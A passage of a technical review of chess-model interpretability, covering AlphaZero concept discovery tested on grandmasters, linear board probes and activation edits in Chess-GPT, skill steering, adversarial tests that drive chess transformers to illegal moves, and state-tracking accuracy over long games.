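This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% rule for choosing the student. The remaining concepts may not be new to people. In McGrath's study, Kramnik thought that the network from step 16,000 still evaluated pieces crudely, so such a student could learn much that any club player already knows.

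The second filter addresses this by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers run AlphaZero's network on positions from each set of games and use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which a set of vectors varies. They then try to rebuild v from the first k directions of the human games, h₁ to hₖ, and from the first k directions of AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ:

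novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each minimum is the error left with the best coefficients β or γ. A positive score means that v can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every k tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

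The comparison favours novelty because the researchers derived v from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should reconstruct it better. A useful control would be to derive vectors from human games in the same way and count how many also qualify as "novel". The score also measures how often certain features occur in games rather than what the players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea well but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

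### Four grandmasters before and after study

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received positions from three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In Phase 1, they chose a move in four positions per concept. In Phase 2, they had a fixed amount of time to study the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Phase 3 tested them on four new positions per concept. The researchers had randomly assigned positions to the two tests, and they never told the players which positions belonged together or what the concepts were.

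The researchers put the total at 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the Phase 1 positions twice. A move was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. These are the scores in the journal version, with percentages recalculated from the counts:

| Player | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
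| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published table lists a gain of +6 for the fourth player. That would fit seven correct answers out of 16, so either the gain or the number of positions is probably a misprint.

All four players improved. If study had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, the chance of this would be 1 in 16. The results for individual concepts are a little stronger. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. If they used the usual formula, 0.12 is too low, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles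 imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, and even this assumes that the 13 results are independent, although they come from only four people.

### A queen sacrifice and a pawn on h6

One grandmaster's score on a concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. In one of the Phase 1 positions for that concept, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop towards the centre, whereas AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

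The reason appears several moves later in AlphaZero's line, which continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. Black's last move uncovers an attack by the bishop on White's queen, but White ignores the threat and takes the knight with 13.hxg4. After 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4, White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven by the usual count, and has no immediate win. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on h7.

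In another, quite different prototype of the same concept, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero begins with the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one continuation, White moves rooks to h3 and f1 and then plays 26.b4, giving up a pawn directly in front of the king to gain space and open lines on that side of the board. The grandmaster missed 21.Qd2 in the test. After seeing the solution, the player called 21.Qd2 a useful move that stops Black's knight from reaching e4 and protects the pawn on f4, but described 26.b4 as "not natural".

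Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two positions share. They suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but many good chess moves fit that description. They also built a graph linking the vector to known concepts, and found that it was related to White's space and to recaptures. The vector may represent a single idea with no name yet, or a mixture of several ideas.

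### Whether the players learned the concepts

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on a Lichess blog, offers a simpler explanation for the missed moves. Strong players often know the relevant idea but overlook a critical move in the variations. For example, 9.Bg5 provokes a weakness, an idea that Schut and colleagues agree is not new. The move is strong because of a queen sacrifice four moves later that works only with the pawn on h6. A grandmaster could miss the sacrifice through weaker calculation without lacking any concept.

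The gains after study also have other possible explanations. In Phase 2, the players saw the solutions to 12 or 16 puzzles in which AlphaZero usually preferred a surprising move. They might have concluded that the obvious move was probably wrong and looked harder for alternatives in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it, because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The Phase 3 positions could also have been easier. Random assignment makes neither test harder on average, but with four positions per concept in each test, their difficulty can differ greatly by chance.

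Professional players can also absorb an engine's style just by studying its play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that professional Go players now leave more interdependent fights unresolved than players did before AlphaGo's victories in 2016, which makes their play more like that of neural engines. The trend started around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. In the chess experiment, Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well from his work with McGrath's group, but the scores are anonymous, so we can't tell how he did.

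The grandmaster experiment had no control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although Schut and colleagues used such a control for the student networks. Researchers could also have players study one concept, then test them on that concept and an unrelated one. If the players had learned the concept, they should improve more on its positions, whereas general alertness to strange moves would help equally with both. The journal version's supporting information contains all the prototypes from the experiment, so other researchers could run these tests with more players, even without access to AlphaZero. They could also try positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting squares of the pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that Schut's group analysed only standard chess.

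Schut's group tested the players only once after study, so even a convincing gain on Phase 3 would not show whether players keep what they learn. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) sets out conditions for a machine's strategy to enter human culture: people must be able to recognise that it is better, learn it from one another and pass it on.

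Later researchers reused the contrast between better and worse lines, including in sparse autoencoders for Leela Chess Zero. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) applies it without looking inside a network. Language models write motifs as short programs that return true or false for a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Anyone can read these programs, which avoids the problem of naming a vector. The paper's method, BinProp, explains a move by selecting motifs that tend to be true after Stockfish's best move and false after a weaker one.

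Press and Golubev also test each motif on positions where the player starts with the best move but later loses the advantage. These positions look much like those where the player keeps it, so they expose motifs that only describe an irrelevant detail of the board. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions: those that keep the advantage, those that lose it later, and those that follow the weaker move. The best language model averaged only 0.296 out of 1 with BinProp, and 0.031 when asked for motifs directly. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference could be due to chance. The motifs explain why one move is better than another, but Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's own reasoning.

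## The board representation Chess-GPT learns from move text

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model trained on game records has to work out the position from the moves. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess as a test of state tracking, the ability to keep an accurate record of a situation as it changes. They trained transformers on games in UCI notation, which writes each move as a starting square and an ending square ("g1f3" for a knight move). Toshniwal's thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), explains how this notation lets researchers test whether a model tracks the board without looking inside it. They enter a game followed by one more starting square, and the model predicts where that piece will go. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the prompt might end with f1, where White has a bishop. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If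 the model predicts g1, it may have lost track of which kind of piece is on f1, since a bishop can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may have missed White's pawn there.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a similar model, Othello-GPT, on the moves of Othello games. They could recover the board from its activations with a small neural network as the probe, but not with a linear probe. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that a linear probe works if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black", "white" or "empty".

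The choice of labels matters because a linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations and cannot multiply two of them together. Let s be +1 for a white disc and −1 for a black one, and let t be +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. The "mine or yours" code is then m = s × t, and recovering the colour s from m requires computing m × t. When each side is to move about equally often, m has almost no correlation with s, so it is of little use to a linear probe trained to predict colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) points out that "mine or yours" is the more natural code for a model that plays both sides, because the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

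These results came from a model trained on randomly generated games. Li's group also trained a model on 132,921 games between people, but the same techniques worked poorly on that model. This left open whether a network develops a usable board representation only when it trains on a very large number of synthetic games.

### Training Chess-GPT

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small. Far more human chess games are available, so Karvonen trained two transformers, the Chess-GPT models, on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times the number of Othello games. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million.

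Both models learn only to predict the next character of a game record. Their vocabulary has 32 characters, and they can read up to 1,023 characters at once, enough for about 92 turns (a turn being one move by each side). Each model trained for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences, which is about 61 billion characters, or roughly nine passes through the dataset.

The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which Karvonen rates at about 1300 Elo. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and it scored 46%. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to ratings of roughly 1400 and 1270, though Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* puts the best model at about 1500. The models were not just replaying memorized games, since in a random sample of 100 of their games, each differed from every training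 game by the tenth turn.

### Probing each square

Karvonen fitted a separate linear probe for each square at each layer. A probe multiplies the layer's 512 activations by a 512 × 13 weight matrix to give one score for each possible state of the square (empty, or occupied by one of the twelve kinds of piece). A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of them from the models' training data.

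The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. In untrained networks of the same two designs, the best probes reached 74.7% and 75.0%. They do this well because at least half the squares are always empty, and early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares. A probe that can detect how far the text has progressed can therefore guess many squares correctly.

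Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, removed most of the advantage of guessing from the move number by ignoring empty squares and pieces that had not left their starting squares. The probes' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed pieces and false alarms, dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98. The probes therefore also succeed on the squares where such guessing helps least.

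Following the Othello result, Karvonen used two sets of probes, one reading the activations at the full stop before each of White's moves and the other at the space before each of Black's. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen's blog post that preceded the paper, reports that a single set of "white or black" probes for both players' turns was right on only 86% of squares. We would expect this if the network codes pieces as "mine" and "yours". But within each set "mine" always means the same colour, so two sets would also succeed if the network used unrelated codes for White's turns and Black's. A more direct test would fit the probes on White's turns and apply them unchanged to Black's.

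The smaller model represents the board most accurately at layer 6 of 8, while the larger model doesn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 of 16. Karvonen had expected it to be most efficient to compute the board as early as possible and spend the remaining layers choosing a move. Since the larger model takes twice as many layers, it may be working on the board and on possible moves at the same time.

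### From squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 99% per square doesn't mean that 99% of boards are right. The blog post reports 99.2% for a 16-layer model trained on 5 million games played by Stockfish. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares correct would be

0.992^64 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives 77% for the larger model in the paper and 56% for the smaller one.

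Karvonen doesn't report whole-board accuracy in either the post or the paper, and the square accuracy is consistent with a wide range of values for it. At 99.2%, the average board has 64 × 0.008, or 0.51, wrong squares. If every faulty board had exactly one wrong square, 49% of boards would be entirely correct. If the errors were concentrated in a few boards, nearly all boards would be. Errors probably cluster somewhat, because a probe that misplaces a piece usually gets two squares wrong, the one where the piece stands and the one where the probe puts it.

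In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in other models, which they trained to output the complete game state after every move. The state consists of 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for details such as castling rights and move counters. On human games, a two-layer transformer predicted 99.45% of the labels and 74.44% of the complete states correctly. If its errors were independent, only 66% of the states would have been correct. A one-layer transformer predicted 95.83% of the labels and 26.69% of the states correctly, compared with the 4% of states expected if errors were independent. The errors in these models therefore tend to cluster in the same states. If Chess-GPT's errors do too, the 60% estimate is too low, but its true accuracy on complete boards is unknown.

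Even if a fifth of the boards contained an error, 99.8% of the moves could still be legal, because a mistake about a pawn on a7 seldom affects whether a rook can move from e1 to e8. The probe may also be wrong where the network is right. Walker and Lyons trained their models to output the board, so errors in that output are the models' own, but Chess-GPT's board can only be inferred through the probe.

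### Computing the board from the move list

The probes locate the board representation but don't show how the network computes it. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) examines a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess game records and proposes an algorithm for this computation.

The architecture limits what such an algorithm can be. A transformer can't keep a board and update it after each move for long, as a person could, because each layer can read only what earlier layers computed at earlier tokens. Suppose an 8-layer network finishes the board for one position at layer 6. When the next move arrives, only layers 7 and 8 can read that board and update it, which leaves at most one layer for the move after that. After 40 moves, the network must therefore work out most of the position afresh from the move list.

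One procedure that fits this limit treats each square separately. To determine what is on f3, it finds the latest move that ended there. If no later move has left f3, the piece that arrived is still there. If no move has ever reached or left f3, its contents haven't changed since the start. Attention heads suit this kind of lookup because they can search the whole move list at once.

Standard notation usually omits a piece's starting square, which makes the board harder to track. To mark g1 as empty after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, the network has to infer that the knight came from there, since White's other knight could not have reached f3. Castling, written O-O, moves a king and a rook without naming any square. When two knights are in the middle of the board, the network may need the positions of both to determine which one moved. These dependencies could explain why an accurate board takes several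 layers to appear.

Chess-GPT may work out the board using many small rules instead of a single procedure. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a forum post about the Othello model, suggests that small rules that raise or lower the evidence for particular facts, and combine it across moves, may be close to the best a transformer of that kind can do. A chess model could similarly have separate rules for each piece and region of the board.

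### Erasing a piece from the internal board

To test whether the network uses this board to choose its moves, Karvonen edited the board in 5,000 positions. In each, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and took the direction the c2 probe uses to detect "my pawn". Subtracting this direction from the residual stream at several layers should erase the pawn from the internal board without changing the text of the game. The edited model then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether they would be legal if the pawn were missing.

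| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited models still make legal moves about 41% of the time on the altered board because some of their sampled moves use other pieces. In the larger model, the edit cut the share of illegal moves on that board from 59.5% to 8.0%.

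The edit also changes which squares the model treats as available to its other pieces, as one would expect if the model uses its internal board to choose moves. If the edit only discouraged the model from moving the removed piece, almost all its moves would still be legal on the real board, but legality there fell to 85.4%. Since 92.0% of the moves were legal with the piece gone, at least 6.6% were legal only with it gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, the square where the pawn actually stands.

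How well an edit worked depended heavily on the layer. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of the smaller model, the best single layer to edit, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing only the first layer gave 7.7%, far below the 41% with no edit, so an edit that early must disrupt the rest of the computation. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, about the same as no edit, probably because the model has largely chosen its move by then.

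The edits were also imprecise, since removing the c2 pawn made the probes detect the other pawns less distinctly. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position and kept any that worked, about 98% of cases succeeded. That figure is an upper limit because he chose the strength after seeing the result.

### Edits with probes and sparse autoencoders

Karvonen didn't report what happens when the edit uses a random direction. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar included this control in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) and also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders. They trained a 12-layer model on Lichess games in UCI notation, with one token per square name. Its moves were legal 99.9% of the time, and most of the illegal ones came just after a pawn promotion. The model by Toshniwal and colleagues made legal moves 97.7%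 of the time.

The probes classified 78% of squares correctly before the first layer and 95% at layers 6 to 8, so this network too builds its representation of the board gradually. At 95% accuracy, the probes get about three squares wrong on an average board. Since the model almost never makes an illegal move, they are probably missing some of what the network represents, but they were still accurate enough to use for editing that representation.

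In one example, after 1.e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues added directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for black pawns on d5 and e7. This changed the internal position to the one after 1.e4 e5, where White's e4 pawn is blocked. The model then gave 76% to moving its d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn.

The main experiment repeatedly edited the model's internal board representation to erase the piece it was about to move, then added up the probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece. With linear-probe edits, this total averaged 88.8%. Edits of the same size in a random direction left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for edits in the probe's direction, so the size of the edit alone does not explain its effect.

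To compare linear probes with sparse autoencoders, Davis and colleagues trained an autoencoder at each layer, with 12,288 features for 768 activations. They derived editing directions from these features both by fitting a linear probe to them and by comparing their averages with and without a given piece on a given square. The paper's summary gives scores of 88% for edits with the ordinary linear probes and 41% for edits with the autoencoders. But the unedited model also scores 41.0% on the altered board, because it already put some probability on moves by other pieces, so the autoencoder edits made almost no difference. Statistical tests found a small improvement, but with over 400,000 edits even a negligible one is detectable.

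Davis and colleagues attribute the failure to the autoencoders' training, in which nothing makes a feature correspond to one piece on one square. Probes also read the board less accurately from the features (88%) than from the original activations (95%). To edit the board, the researchers converted the features back into a single direction and added it to the residual stream. They didn't switch off individual features that represent a piece, so the experiment doesn't rule out all editing with sparse features.

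### Estimating and steering playing strength

Information about the players' skill, as well as the board position, helps a model predict the next character, because a 1200-rated player and a 2200-rated player will often choose different moves in the same position. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input, but the Chess-GPT models never receive them.

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most players in the dataset have similar ratings. For a clearer test, Karvonen then trained probes to separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. They were right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 88.6% on the smaller one, against about 70% on untrained networks. Accuracy was highest at the last layer, later than the layer where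 probes read the board most accurately, so Karvonen suggests that the rating estimate influences the choice among moves the model has already computed.

To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He called the difference the "skill vector". Adding it to the model's activations should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the model's average score in each condition.

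| Model and start | No steering | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, steering towards higher skill raised the larger model's rating by only about 23 Elo points and the smaller one's by 36. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best. The training games had an average rating of 1,690, which is higher than the models' own level, so the models may already be playing normal games about as well as they can.

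Both models lost about 490 points when steered downwards. Karvonen required that at least 98% of moves stay legal, so the vector did not simply garble the output. Some of the loss may still be general damage to the models, because Karvonen reported no comparison with a random vector.

The games with random openings are more informative. The skill vector raised the larger model's score in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%, an improvement that random damage to the model would not produce. Karvonen attributes the low score without the vector to the model predicting more weak moves, because a game with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players. The rating probe supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. A model trained to predict people's moves can therefore play below its ability, and the skill vector partly corrects this.

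Converted to Elo, the larger model's drop in strength after random openings was about 420 points, and steering recovered about 230 of them. Some of the remaining drop could come from a less accurate internal board. Walker and Lyons found that their largest models predicted at least 99.95% of complete states correctly in human games, but only 96.6% to 99.0% in random games of the same length. Karvonen didn't report how accurate Chess-GPT's board is after random openings.

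### The same position by different routes

Players can often reach the same position by playing moves in different orders. If a network represents the position rather than the moves that led to it, its activations should be similar whichever order it reads. Davis and colleagues tested this by grouping 200,000 move sequences by final position, with a cut-off of ten sequences per group. They then measured the cosine similarity between activation vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

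At every layer, vectors from the same position were more alike than vectors from the general population. The difference in average similarity was 0.04 before the first layer, 0.49 at layer 6 and 0.70 at layer 12. Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is "path independent" and that the same edit should therefore work regardless of which moves led to a position.

The test shows only that these vectors are much more alike than vectors from unrelated games, not that they are the same. Positions that recur so often probably come from the opening, and two games that reach the same opening position usually do so by nearly the same moves in a different order. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the shared moves rather than the shared position. A better comparison would use pairs of games whose moves overlap just as much but lead to different positions.

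Retaining some of the game's history can also help a network predict human moves. The position after 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 is identical to the one after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, but in the first game Black left a pawn undefended on the first turn and White didn't take it. Chess-GPT estimates playing strength from the moves, so it should predict weaker play in the first game than in the second.

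## Whether a decodable board keeps a model's moves legal

Karvonen's larger Chess-GPT model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a probe reads nearly every square of its board correctly, but the model can still make an illegal move during a game. If 99.85% of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it will make at least one illegal move in about 5% of 35-move games. The legal-move rate and the probe's accuracy are also averages over ordinary play, and an opponent that looks for positions the model handles badly may find many more errors.

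Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built such opponents. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal move. Nobody can check every sequence, but one counterexample shows that a model is not sound.

### A legal game that ends in an illegal reply

In these tests, the attacker plays White and the model plays Black. The attacker may only make legal moves. It can see the probabilities the model gives to possible replies, but it cannot change the model. Each game starts with ten moves from a training game, and the model then always plays its most probable reply. The attack succeeds if the model plays an illegal move or predicts that the game has ended when it hasn't.

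The strongest attack looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, the attacker finds the illegal reply b to which the model gives the highest probability M, then plays the move for which this probability is greatest:

a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

The game and probabilities in this example are invented. The ten opening moves are 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.O-O Nf6 5.d4 Be7. Black's knight on c6 is between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8, with nothing on d7, so it is pinned and cannot legally move. If White plays 6.Nc3, the model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 1%. If White plays 6.d5, a pawn attacks the pinned knight, and the model assigns 46% to the illegal retreat 6...Nb8, more than to any legal reply. The attacker therefore plays 6.d5, and the model answers with an illegal move.

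If Black's other bishop were on d7, the same retreat would be legal. A model that has learned to move a knight when a pawn attacks it will usually be right. It could represent all 64 squares correctly here and still play Nb8 if it failed to account for the pin.

Balogh and Jelasity tested four other ways of choosing White's moves. In one, White plays the legal move after which a board probe decodes the position least accurately. In another, from earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, White plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, perhaps 6.Bh6 here, which gives away a bishop. The other two are baselines, in which White plays a random legal move or the legal move with the highest probability.

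### Failure rates across training sets and objectives

The researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six datasets. Three contain games of random legal moves (500,000, 2 million and 10 million games). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. No training game is longer than 150 moves.

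They trained models on each dataset with four objectives. The first is standard next-token prediction. The second trains the model to give equal probability to every legal token, so that it can learn the difference between an illegal move and a bad one. The other two add a linear board probe to each of these objectives and train it together with the model, in the hope of improving the model's internal representation of the board.

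On unseen games, the models trained on the largest dataset of each kind predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The table shows how often two of these models, both trained with standard next-token prediction, failed under attack. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games.

| How White chooses its moves | Trained on 10M random games: all failures | Trained on 10M random games: illegal moves only | Trained on Lichess: all failures | Trained on Lichess, after 60 random moves: all failures |
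|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Model's most likely legal move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Model's least likely legal move | 51.6% | 25.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Largest probe error | 54.1% | 13.4% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Most likely illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | about 39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 models is sound. The Lichess model fails least often when games start with moves from its training data, and much more often after random openings. After 20 random moves, the strongest attack already succeeds in 66.7% of games. For ordinary openings, the success rate rises from 39% to 48.1% with an attack variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

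However, many failures are wrongly predicted endings rather than illegal moves. These endings make up half of the strongest attack's successes against the model trained on random games. When White plays the Lichess model's most likely moves, 21.2% of games fail this way and only 3.0% fail through an illegal move. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, so a model that predicts an early ending may be imitating its training data correctly.

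Game length also distorts the comparison between objectives. On ordinary games, the Lichess model trained to treat all legal moves alike makes legal predictions 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.85% for the standard model. Yet against random moves it fails in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for the standard model, probably because the standard model usually wins before it can fail. The standard model's games last about 60 moves, while the other model's last about 142, close to the 150-move limit in training.

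Balogh and Jelasity found that many models break down once a game runs past the length covered in training, and took this as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board. But these models use a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond that length. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with LLaMA-style transformers, which encode text position differently, some could make legal moves past move 150. At least part of the breakdown therefore comes from how the models encode text position.

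### The probe's board and the model's moves

A decodable board is not enough to keep a model's moves legal. On ordinary Lichess games, a probe trained together with the model classifies 100.0% of squares correctly after rounding, compared with 97.0% for a probe fitted afterwards. Yet the strongest attack still succeeds against the jointly trained model in about 35% of games, and in 79.7% after 60 random moves.

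Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that in most of their models the board the probe decodes has no causal role in predicting the next token. They offer three kinds of evidence but, unlike Karvonen and Davis's group, did not edit the board.

The researchers calculated which small change to the last layer's activations would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the model's prediction error. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The last layer is also a poor place to test, because a model could use its board representation in the middle layers and use it little in the last. In Karvonen's smaller model, board edits worked at a middle layer but not at the last.

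In the standard Lichess model, only 19% of the illegal moves produced by the probe-error attack would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board. (The paper's text describes this figure the other way round, but only the caption's description fits the paper's conclusion.) The other 81% were illegal even on the probe's board, so the probe's errors don't explain them. In models trained on only 500,000 games, between 26% and 58% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, so some of those models' errors may come from a wrong internal board that the probe also detects.

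Finally, they argue that misleading the probe is a poor way to make a model fail, sometimes no better than the baselines. But this comparison also counts wrongly predicted endings as failures. If we count only illegal moves, the probe-error attack did better than random moves against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Positions that the probe gets wrong do seem to be harder for the model, although unusual positions could cause errors in both for separate reasons.

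A correct board at the last layer doesn't ensure a legal move, and most illegal moves in the well-trained models don't follow from an error in that board. But the tests don't rule out that the model uses a board in earlier layers, so the results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's.

### Keeping an exact board over long games

A wrong board could still explain some failures in unusual games. Walker and Lyons provide evidence on this by comparing their state-predicting models, which were trained on human games. One is a transformer, which can access the whole move list, and the other three are recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which update a fixed-size memory after each move. They tested the models on games of random legal moves, which last 328 moves on average, compared with 69 in the human test games.

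The table gives the percentage of complete states that the largest version of each model (35 to 43 million parameters) predicted correctly at different stages of these random games.

| Moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 80–100 | 89.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 160–180 | 80.0% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
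| 240–260 | 72.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 13.2% |
| 320–340 | 37.6% | 34.5% | 46.4% | 1.3% |
| 400–420 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

Mamba-3 holds up best, but no model gets a single complete state right between moves 500 and 520. Much of the late collapse may come from errors in the move counter rather than the pieces. Human games seldom last 240 moves, so the models saw few high move numbers in training, and a wrong move counter makes the whole state wrong. When only the 64 squares are counted, Mamba-3 has the board right in 92.1% of all positions in the random games, Gated DeltaNet in 87.4%, SLiCE in 85.0% and the transformer in 81.3%. Gated DeltaNet gets its counters right only 65.9% of the time, which accounts for much of its sudden drop.

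In human games, these models predicted 99.93% to 99.98% of states correctly even when the position had never occurred in training, so they did not just memorise positions. They were less accurate in random games, and an incorrect board state could therefore cause some of the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity's models make after random openings.

### Illegal moves when the prompt contains the position

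Language models also play illegal moves when the prompt contains the current position, so losing track of the moves can't be the only cause. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested this on 600 positions from 300 checkmate puzzles, with each position written as a line of text. One of the models was ChessGPT (not Karvonen's Chess-GPT), a general language model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on chess data. Its base version gave a legal move in 83.7% of positions.

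Tang gives an example of an illegal answer, Rxc7. White has a rook on c1 and a queen on c3, so the rook can't get past the queen to c7. The queen could have made the capture.

To test how brittle the models were, Tang added a sentence to the prompt giving the number of moves in which the player could force checkmate. This doesn't affect which moves are legal, but the share of legal moves fell from 76.3% to 66.3% for the chat version of ChessGPT, and from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, the general model from which Feng's group made ChessGPT. The share rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA, another general model. Feng's group had reported that such a hint raised the accuracy of ChessGPT's base version in finding the best move from 26.5% to 71.4%. In Tang's test, that accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

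Tang also trained a small model, KinGPT, on chess positions paired with their best moves. After training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, it gave legal moves in 98.5% of the test positions and the best move in 81.7%. For a version trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish games, the figures were 28.3% and 2.2%. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a model's moves are legal.

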